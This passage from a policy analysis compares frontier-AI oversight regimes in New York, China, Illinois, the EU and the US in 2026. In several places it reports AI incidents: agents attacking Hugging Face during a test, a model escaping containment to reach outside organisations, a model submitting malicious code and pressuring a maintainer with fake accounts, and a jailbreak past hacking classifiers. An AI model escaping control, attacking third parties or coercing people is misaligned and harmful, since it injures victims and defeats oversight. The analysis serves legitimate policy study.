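Hochul gave vagueness as her reason for these cuts, so it is hard to say how many were due to lobbying. The trade group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the result on the day she signed, calling alignment with California's law "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy". The duties that survived from the June bill were the published safety plan, its yearly review and the 72-hour deadline.

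The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 roughly shows what New York gave up. The June text would have taken effect in March 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it. Under that text, a critical failure of a developer's technical controls, or a model acting on its own without a user's request, counted as a safety incident if it was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The text made no exception for tests. OpenAI could have disputed whether the attack was evidence of that kind, or whether the models were operating in New York, but it would have had a weaker case for not reporting the attack than it had in California.

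The release ban would not have helped, because the June text did not count evaluating a model as deploying it. In this case, New York lost more by narrowing the reporting duty than by dropping the ban.

### What a register adds

The final act created an office in the Department of Financial Services, the agency that supervises New York's banks and insurers. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported that the office's first full-time employee arrived only in September 2026. The office opened its registration portal on November 10, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Large developers have until January 1, 2027, to register. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that, a week after the portal opened, Attorney General Letitia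 James announced a separate unit to enforce the act.

*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as reproduced by Public.law, bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement names the company, its offices and three people whom officials can contact. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it, or did in the past five years. Companies renew the statement every two years, and the office publishes a list of those that have filed.

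Officials receive incident reports only when something has gone wrong and the developer accepts that the law covers it, whereas a register gives them a list of companies beforehand. Large developers must send New York's office the same quarterly summaries of internal risk that California requires, and the register lets officials see who has not sent one. In California, Bauer-Kahan could not tell whether anyone was complying with SB 53. New York's office will at least know whom to ask, and it will have a contact to call when another company discovers an attack.

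An agency funded by general taxation can lose its staff in a bad budget year. The fee reduces that risk by letting New York charge the cost of its experts to the companies they supervise. Because the act doesn't cap the total, developers have some reason to watch what the office spends.

This register lists companies, though, and collects much less information than the register of models that McKernon and colleagues proposed. The statute does not require companies to report a model's size, training compute or test results, so officials will not learn from a filing that a very large training run has begun.

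A company that fails to register faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the minimum revenue at which the rule applies. Wiley's lawyers think the attorney general could also seek up to $1 million for a missing statement. Both sums are small for a large developer, and the embarrassment of being absent from a public list might matter more, especially to a company that sells to banks.

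### Duties that an agency can change

California's emergency office can only advise the legislature to change SB 53. New York's office may adopt regulations "as needed" to carry out the act, and may consider further reporting or publication duties that would improve safety and transparency. The act's examples are information about what happened after an incident, plans for sharing information, and sending safety frameworks directly to the office.

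The office cannot rewrite the definition of a critical safety incident that New York copied from California, but it could probably create a separate duty, such as reporting any loss of control over a model during testing, whether or not it hurt anyone. The office would propose the regulation, take comments and adopt it, without needing new legislation. A company might sue, arguing that the office was evading the limits the legislature had set, so the exact extent of its rulemaking power will remain uncertain until a court rules.

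The office can ask for more information, but the act does not let it delay a release, require a safeguard or shut down a model. A later superintendent of financial services could use the same power to ask for less. The act already lets a developer propose a different timetable for its quarterly summaries, if the office agrees.

The public will learn little for some time, because the office's first yearly report, with anonymised information about incidents, is not due until January 2028, a year after California's. Without waiting for it, Hochul said in September 2026, a few days after Newsom's executive order, that New York might need a kill switch for AI (Edwards, 2026, *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*). *AI 'kill switches' and the TERMINATOR Act* (Clark, 2026) described a new bill that would build on the RAISE Act, which had not yet taken effect. Hochul has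 since said that AI regulation will be a key topic in her next annual address (Wilson, 2026, *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*).

### Registration as permission in China

China's filing system shows how a registration duty can become a limit. Since March 1, 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could sway public opinion or mobilise people have had to file them with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, within ten working days of starting the service. Rules on synthetic images, audio and text extended the duty in January 2023. Formally, companies only had to notify the regulator after launch, much as with a register of chemicals.

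The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 15, 2023, added a security assessment. Companies now complete the filing before they launch a chatbot to the public, because officials test the service and can leave the filing unfinished. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies are to keep at least 2,000 test questions and make sure the model refuses at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse. Much of this testing concerns political content. The Cyberspace Administration had accepted 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024 and more than 600 by November 2025, so a company that meets the conditions can expect approval.

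Like the Chinese rule, New York's clause forbids operating without a filing, but the act gives the office no ground for refusing a complete statement, while the Chinese regulator judges how the model behaves. People who fear that gathering information leads to restriction can point to China, where a filing duty turned into an approval process in about eighteen months. But the Chinese government wanted control over public speech from the start. An American agency would need new legislation to do the same, and the First Amendment would prevent much of it.

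China's government can therefore keep a model from the public, a power New York lacks. That power would not necessarily help with a dangerous model in a laboratory, because the Interim Measures do not apply to systems that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China.

### Illinois keeps the audits

Lawmakers dropped outside audits from the RAISE Act between March and June 2025 and from SB 53 later that year. Illinois kept them in SB 315, which became law in July 2026 and takes effect in 2027. It is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor can check whether a company follows its published safety plan, which neither a register nor an incident report can show.

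The Illinois audits also complement laws in other states. California has created credentials for auditors but doesn't require companies to hire one, and the Illinois requirement gives people a reason to train as auditors. New York can demand more documents if the first audits find something worth asking about. Nobody planned this, and Illinois may not accept California's credentials, but the three legislatures have tried different ways of learning about the same few companies.

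Some free-market analysts accept this approach. AEI, the think tank that published Rinehart's case for waiting, also published a study of the three state laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Assemblyman Alex Bores, a former computer engineer, sponsored the RAISE Act and then ran for Congress in Manhattan. He became the best-known target of Leading the Future, a network of political funds that favours light regulation. Investors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched the network in August 2025 with more than $100 million, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*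 reported that Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, also gave money.

The fund spent about $8 million against Bores, eight times the largest fine the final act allows for a first violation. Bores warned during the campaign that the spending would deter other state legislators and members of Congress (Newsday, 2026). Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who founded a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such funds are partly "about sending a signal to other politicians". Legislators who regulate AI without consulting the industry can expect such funds to target them.

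Funds that favour stronger safety rules, including one backed by Anthropic, spent $19 million to support Bores. He lost the Democratic primary on June 23, 2026, to Micah Lasher, a fellow state legislator, who won 39 per cent of the vote. Lasher then promised to pursue the same AI agenda and told both companies that he would not take direction from them.

This is weak evidence that the attack worked. Observers expected Lasher to win, and a fund backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting him. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported no sign that candidates would now avoid pro-safety positions. Rogelberg found that AI companies had gained very little from their spending on 35 elections nationwide. Voters in one survey ranked AI 29th among 39 issues.

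The campaign does show that an industry will fight hard over an information-gathering rule. By December 2025 legislators had agreed to drop the release ban, and most of the race took place after that. But some donors may have been punishing Bores for the bill he first wrote, and others may have worried about what a successful state law would lead to. "Industry opposition" is also too simple a description, since developers disagree about state regulation and Anthropic supported the other side.

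### What opponents object to

The most common complaint is that state laws make companies follow different rules for the same model. New York allows 72 hours for an incident report and California allows 15 days, but companies can meet both deadlines by working to the shorter one. The two states also use the same compute and revenue thresholds. The problem would be worse if one state forbade what another required. It would also be worse if states defined incidents differently, because a company's lawyers would spend the first hours of an emergency sorting out definitions.

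A more principled version of the objection is that developers train one model for the whole country, so a condition set by New York may in effect govern what people in Texas can use. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains that federal lawyers may argue on this basis that the state is interfering with interstate commerce. The argument would have been strong against the release ban in the June bill, but it seems weaker against a duty to send New York a form, which leaves the model unchanged.

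Companies also worry about cost and trade secrets. The direct cost is small for firms with more than $500 million in revenue, although it rises with each state that adds its own forms. The act lets companies remove trade secrets from what they publish if they describe what kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years. Incident reports and internal risk summaries are exempt from public records requests. Thieves could still steal the state's confidential files, as Anderljung and colleagues warned.

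The legal objection to information rules is that they compel speech. The First Amendment limits a government's power to make people say things as well as its power to silence them. Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, shows that this objection can defeat an information rule. The bill would have made AI platforms warn users that answers might be inaccurate. The legislature passed it almost unanimously after Meta's assistant invented harassment allegations against state legislators. Trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta warned of constitutional violations. Hochul vetoed the bill in November 2026, partly because it would also have covered artistic work.

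This objection can also succeed against requirements to report to officials. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report to the attorney general how they defined and handled hate speech and similar categories. The judges thought the state was forcing companies to express views on contested subjects. American courts are more willing to let governments demand plain facts, such as the date a model escaped from a test. A safety framework falls between the two, because a company has to explain which risks it considers catastrophic and what response it considers adequate.

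### Washington's attempts to stop state laws

Pre-emption means that a federal rule overrides or bars state laws on the same subject. In May 2025, while the RAISE Act was before New York's legislature, the House of Representatives put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, a form of pre-emption, into a large budget bill. The moratorium included no federal safety standard to replace those laws. The Senate removed it on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. If it had become law, New York, California and Illinois could not have enforced their frontier AI laws until 2035.

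President Trump then issued an executive order on December 11, 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. He directed federal agencies to challenge state laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI. The Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force is to bring the court challenges. DWT's lawyers also expect the government to threaten to withhold federal money, and they named New York's and California's laws as possible prime targets.

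An order of this kind cannot set a state law aside. Only Congress, a federal agency acting under authority from Congress, or a court applying the Constitution can. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has contested every such federal move since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An unsigned explainer, Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* (2026), identifies Colorado as the test case. Colorado's original law dealt with discrimination by automated systems, so a ruling on it might settle little about reporting duties for frontier models.

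The most serious proposal in Congress came on June 4, 2026, from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their draft would suspend state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). In exchange, the government would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). The draft would also write existing federal programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026).

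House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer groups also objected. One safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is now possible. In early December 2026, the three state laws still stood.

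### Pre-emption with nothing in its place

Congress can override state AI laws at any time, so leaving them in force doesn't limit its future choices. If it bars them without passing a rule of its own, the states lose options and the federal government gains no new ones. Winter and Bullock warn that a later Congress might never pass the law needed to undo the bar. Until one did, nobody would be collecting the reports.

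If a government cancelled the office and later wanted it back, the lost time would be the hardest thing to replace. The RAISE Act takes effect 21 months after Gounardes introduced it, and its first public report is due a year after that. The government would have to find staff, build a secure channel for reports and write regulations again, while the companies and their models kept changing. Cancelling the office would also hurt states without such laws, because New York's office may pass reports to other governments. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sharing them securely through an existing platform for financial regulators.

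These reports can still be useful even though no New York official can stop a dangerous model. An office with a register, experts and files makes it quicker to add that power later, as Bauer-Kahan is trying to do in California by amending SB 53. The earlier expected-value calculation, in which reporting that nobody acts on came out slightly worse than no rule at all, left out this benefit because it covered a single decision about a single technology.

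Pre-emption is harder to judge when it replaces state rules with federal ones. A three-year suspension beginning in January 2027 would cancel Illinois's first two yearly audits, in 2028 and 2029. Under the Obernolte–Trahan draft, federal auditors would inspect the four named companies six times in the same period. A government might well learn more from those inspections, but it would depend on a single administration to carry them out and to publish or act on the findings. The 2023 reporting duty ended on a new president's first day in office. An audit duty in a statute would be harder to cancel, though officials could still neglect it.

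Supporters of a temporary suspension hope that the expiry date would force Congress to write a lasting federal law. It might, but companies that are content with no law would have reason to ask for an extension. Leading the Future still had about $50 million in June 2026, and Rogelberg observed that it suits the fund when Congress moves slowly.

The RAISE Act already contains a less drastic way to avoid duplication. New York's office can designate a federal reporting standard that is at least as strict as its own, and developers that follow it then satisfy the state's standard too. A developer must still send New York a copy of each incident report, and it breaks state law if it fails to meet the federal standard. If the federal standard disappeared or became weaker, the office would have to withdraw the designation, and the state's own reporting duty would apply again.

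## The European Union: reporting duties with a power to restrict models

The *EU AI Act* (2024) requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to send notices and reports to the European Commission, the European Union's executive. Unlike New York's office, the Commission can also use the Act to make them restrict or withdraw a model. The worked example supported this combination of reports and a stop power. The Commission has held that power since August 2, 2026, and is now deciding whether to open formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic.

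### From notice to safety report

The Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Article 53 requires developers to document how they trained and tested the model, show the Commission this documentation on request, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties, and Article 51 presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

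Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will cross it. The second condition matters because large clusters are fast. A developer with 100,000 H100 chips in use half the time reaches 10²⁵ operations in just over two days. If it could wait two weeks after that, a 23-day run of 10²⁶ operations would be about 70 per cent complete by the time it notified the Commission.

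The threshold works as a filter, much as Heim and Koessler recommended. A developer whose model is above it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing such a risk. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can alert officials to models below the threshold. The power to designate these models helps because better algorithms make smaller training runs more dangerous, but it depends on somebody noticing the model.

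Article 55 then requires the developer to test the model, including adversarially, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. The Commission counts chemical and biological weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights among the systemic risks, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The duties to reduce risk and secure the model go beyond information-gathering, because a developer that reported a serious risk but did nothing about it would break the law.

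The article does not say how much testing is enough. To fill that gap, the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice, drafted by outside experts, on July 10, 2025. Developers that sign its safety chapter write a safety framework and send the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises these models, a report on each model's risks and safeguards by the time they release the model. In some cases they may send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 working days later. To define "undue delay", the Code gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Developers that do not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

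These rules do not require a licence, so a developer can release a model without approval. Officials may therefore receive the safety report on the same day that the developer publishes the model's weights, a step that cannot be undone.

### Who signed the Code, and who asked for a delay

Companies lobbied to delay the general-purpose rules just before they took effect. In late June 2025 the European branch of CCIA, the trade association that had commented on the American reporting rule, asked European leaders to pause the Act. On July 3 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year delay of both the general-purpose rules and the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, rejected the idea the next day, saying "there is no stop the clock".

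Most large developers then signed the Code. By August 1, 2025, about two dozen companies had signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google signed while warning that the Act and the Code could slow AI in Europe. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said on July 18 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the rest. No major Chinese developer had signed.

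xAI's partial signature suggests that safety reports were not what developers disliked most, since it rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright. More generally, the industry complains that the law makes companies hire lawyers instead of engineers, as Euronews (2026) summarised the argument. Mistral asked for a delay and signed the Code within about a month. A company may prefer no rule and still want to influence how officials apply the rule it gets.

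The campaign for delay succeeded for a different part of the Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of changes, which became the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It entered into force on July 27, 2026, and moved the main high-risk duties, which cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. Duties for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices moved by a year, to August 2, 2028. According to the official text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), technical standards and national authorities' preparations were late, which made the burden on companies heavier than lawmakers had expected.

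The Omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2, 2025, or the Commission's power to enforce them, which began a year later. It also gave the AI Office the job of supervising most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot, and the power to enter the company's European premises and copy its records. The Omnibus also bans AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has applied since December 2, 2026, and covers selling and using such systems, but according to the recitals it should not stop developers from building the technical capability.

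### What the Commission can order

For the first year, nobody could enforce developers' duties. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported in August 2025 that the Commission would rely on alerts from the scientific panel until the Commission could use its enforcement powers, although it was still recruiting the panel's members. The Commission could investigate, order corrections and impose fines only from August 2, 2026 (Soares, 2026).

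Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators may ask for the weights, the source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model, with all the access that employees have. They may also require the developer to switch off logging so that the company cannot watch what they test.

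Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model where this is "necessary and appropriate". Because the Act sets no numerical trigger for these restrictions, officials have to justify each decision, which the developer can challenge in court.

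Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules. The 3 per cent limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, several hundred times the $1 million maximum for a violation of California's SB 53. The same limits apply to a company that ignores a request for information or gives a misleading answer, so withholding evidence of an offence can bring as large a fine as the offence itself.

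The ordinary procedure is slow. Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. In emergencies, Article 5 of the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens a case. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage and evidence that the developer appears, at first sight, to have broken the Act.

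This shortcut may be vulnerable to legal challenge. The AI Act itself does not mention interim measures against developers of general-purpose models. It lets the Commission write detailed rules for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in fines, and a company could argue that a power to block a release exceeds that authority. Article 101 also does not list disobeying an interim measure as a ground for a fine. The Commission might well win, but a dispute during an emergency would use up the time the shortcut was meant to save.

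### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's powers began less than two weeks after OpenAI revealed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic also disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews.

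Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, told the scientific panel on October 9 that the first requests for information had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. She said they covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The panel held a special meeting that day to discuss models that had escaped control, whether people can still monitor models, and recursive self-improvement. Nemko, a testing and certification company, pointed out that a request for information is not a finding that anyone has broken the law.

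Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission could open formal investigations that month. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the decision could slip to January and that officials wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organisations. A spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

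### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

Several lawyers doubt that the Commission can win such a case, because both incidents happened during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents this as the main uncertainty. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of a model before a company places it on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then. Lawmakers wanted to let researchers experiment without filing paperwork for models that the public might never use.

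Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 gives this view some support, because it requires developers to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use. The word "development" would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. A developer can answer that the duty begins only once the model is on the market, and then also covers how the company built it.

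The exemption also ends when a model is released. The Next Web reported that one of the two OpenAI models involved was Sol, the company's flagship. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in the EU when the test took place, the exemption would be a weaker defence for that model, though perhaps not for the other.

Article 2(8) says that the exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions". The agents broke into a working company, but the Act defines real-world testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and OpenAI had planned a closed test. It would therefore be harder than it sounds for the Commission to argue that the exemption does not apply, although it is odd that failed containment should leave a developer better protected than an open trial. Other European law still applies to research, so an attack on a European company could be illegal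 under rules against hacking.

The Court of Justice would settle the question only if a company challenged a decision, which could take years. The exemption also limits the Commission's power to stop a model. Restricting, withdrawing and recalling all concern a model's place on the market, and a model under test is not on the market. Neither is one that a company uses only internally to speed up its own research, which is how recursive self-improvement would probably begin. Even if the Commission had held all its powers in June, it could not have used withdrawal to halt OpenAI's test.

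In the worked example, suppose that half of all dangers appear before release, when the Commission can't stop them, and that it catches every danger that appears later. The probability *a* that officials act on a danger in time is then 0.5, and reporting is worth 7.5 − 20 × 0.5 = −2.5. That is far better than having no rule (−12) but worse than a permanent stop (0). The figure of one-half is invented, but the example shows that a stop power limited to released models is worth much less if the danger comes from unreleased ones.

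### Whether ready-made powers made the response faster

The Commission already had a stop power, but so far it has not responded to this incident noticeably faster than California, which had none. It sent its requests for information in October, after California's attorney general had already subpoenaed OpenAI. He then sued the company before the Commission had decided whether to open a case.

This case is not a fair test of how the Commission would handle an emergency, however. The attacks were over before it could have ordered anything, so officials had good reason to proceed carefully. The powers were also new. Before enforcement began, the Brussels news agency Agence Europe reported that the AI Office had about 140 employees, 40 of whom worked on AI safety. That is a small team to oversee several developers, though far larger than New York's.

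The Commission's powers may have made more difference to the information it received. The voluntary documents disappointed the Commission, much as OpenAI's answer to the subpoena disappointed California's attorney general. But the Commission could then send a request backed by a fine of up to 3 per cent of turnover, and both companies replied. Nobody outside the Commission knows whether the replies are complete.

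Advance powers should save more time if a released model turns out to be dangerous, because the Commission can act without waiting for a new law, whereas California would first have to pass one. But the Commission would still have to hear of the danger. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Losing control of a model is not on the list. The Code covers more, with a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but it applies only to companies that have signed, and, as with OpenAI, reporting depends on the company knowing that its own model was responsible.

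Officials must also be willing to use the power. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Euronews that the American government might treat enforcement as an attack on US commercial interests, as it had with Europe's rules for digital markets. Most of the developers concerned are American, so withdrawing a model from the European market could start a trade dispute. Withdrawal would also protect Europe only in part, because the developer could keep selling the model elsewhere, and an agent running in California can attack a French company even if the model isn't sold in France.

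### What the Commission can change, and what needs a new law

Some parts of the European regime are easier to revise than others. The Commission can move the 10²⁵ threshold through a delegated act, a kind of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects. The definition of a serious incident and the research exemption are in the Act itself, and only Parliament and the Council can amend them.

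| Part of the rules | Who can change it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | The AI Office, with developers and experts | No fixed period |
| Compute threshold, contents of developers' documentation | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Drafting, plus usually three to six months |
| Definition of a serious incident, research exemption, enforcement powers | Parliament and the Council, on a proposal from the Commission | About 8 months for the Omnibus, 39 for the original Act |

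If training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, the largest runs will be about two and a half times larger in eight months and about ninety times larger in 39 months. Eight months is probably close to the best case, because a deadline forced lawmakers to hurry and many companies wanted the change. Parliament adopted its position on the Omnibus on June 16, 2026 (Council of the European Union, 2026), and the EU published the final text on July 24, three days after OpenAI's disclosure. Lawmakers had just finished amending the Act when the incident exposed its most important gap, so closing it will require another proposal.

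The slow procedure also protects the rules. An American president ended the federal reporting duty with one signature, but no single official can repeal the AI Act. The general-purpose duties stayed in place when some of Europe's largest companies asked for a two-year delay, and a later Parliament could weaken them only openly and with the Council's agreement. The Commission's right to adjust the threshold is easier to remove, because either the Parliament or the Council can revoke it at any time.

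The Omnibus did remove one flexible tool, the Commission's power under the original Article 56 to approve a code of practice and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The Commission can therefore no longer use that power to extend the Code to companies that refused to sign, such as Meta. It can still write binding common rules if the AI Office finds the Code inadequate, but it would first have to declare inadequate a code that most large developers have signed.

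## Washington in 2026: early access to models and a forced withdrawal

The United States forced the withdrawal of two AI models seven weeks before the European Commission gained the power to order a model off the market, although Congress had passed no law for that purpose. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its two most advanced models, and the company shut them off for everyone the same day. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order that asked developers to show new models to the government voluntarily and ruled out licences. In *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system.

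### Testing by agreement

The Commerce Department could already learn about new models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests them under agreements with developers. According to the Congressional Research Service, earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the government access to major new models before and after their release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by CAISI's parent agency, NIST. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology policy, notes that these developers may hand over versions with reduced safeguards or none. Testers can then measure capabilities that safeguards would otherwise block.

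CAISI cannot require a company to hand over a model, and the earlier agreements did not provide for publishing the test results. Britain's AI Security Institute, which also tests models before release, depends on the companies' cooperation as well. If either body finds a danger, it can warn the company and its own government, but it cannot delay the release.

Both governments helped to test Anthropic's Fable 5 before its release in June. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human expert. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations that defend software. It sold Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests related to hacking. Testers spent thousands of hours looking for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past such safeguards. None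 of them found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company expected that somebody eventually would find one, so the result showed only that misusing Fable 5 was difficult.

Testing models without safeguards has risks of its own. In July 2026 the British institute tested Mythos 5 with internet access and without hacking safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found no resulting harm. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), it described replaying the scenario and telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked no less often, even though it often said, when researchers asked it separately,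 that such an attack would be harmful. A public body that runs its own tests can publish this kind of detail, whereas California's incident reports need to contain little more than a date and a short summary.

Such work needs money and staff. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials directly.

### An order without licences

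Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, was meant to make early access more systematic. It directed the National Security Agency and other agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, use it to decide which models to cover, and write a voluntary framework by August 1. A developer that takes part gives the government up to 30 days with a model before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Under one clause, nothing in the order authorises any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

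Even a voluntary review drew opposition because it could delay a release. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days for the review and that some industry officials wanted 14. Trump cancelled the signing planned for May 21. PBS quoted him saying that America was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the think tank CSIS, attributes the cancellation partly to technology executives and describes the 30 days as a likely compromise. Companies that had complained mildly about quarterly paperwork in 2024 objected more strongly to the possible loss of three months of sales.

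The order covers models based only on their hacking abilities, and developers can decline to take part. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, points out that the 30 days count back from a planned release, so a company that keeps a model for its own use has no obligation to the government. The institute would require companies to disclose any system, at any stage of development, that matches their most capable ones on the classified test.

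The order does preserve one option, a mandatory system. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a government benchmark for dangerous abilities is the foundation such a system would need. If a later Congress wanted to create one, officials would not have to start from nothing.

### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic released the two models on June 9. Researchers at Amazon then got past Fable 5's safeguards and prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes press reports that an American company had taken such concerns to senior officials. The government therefore acted on a tip, three days after the release, and not on information from a reporting rule.

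Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It barred the company from giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a copy of a Bloomberg report. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not reliably check its users' nationality that quickly, so it suspended both models worldwide.

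Freifeld, who saw the letter, reported that Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models. Lutnick did not explain how this would happen or what evidence he had. Anthropic said officials had described the jailbreak to it only verbally. A person close to the company told Reuters, in a report carried by the Miami Herald, that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. If so, either the testers missed the technique or officials changed their minds about how much it mattered.

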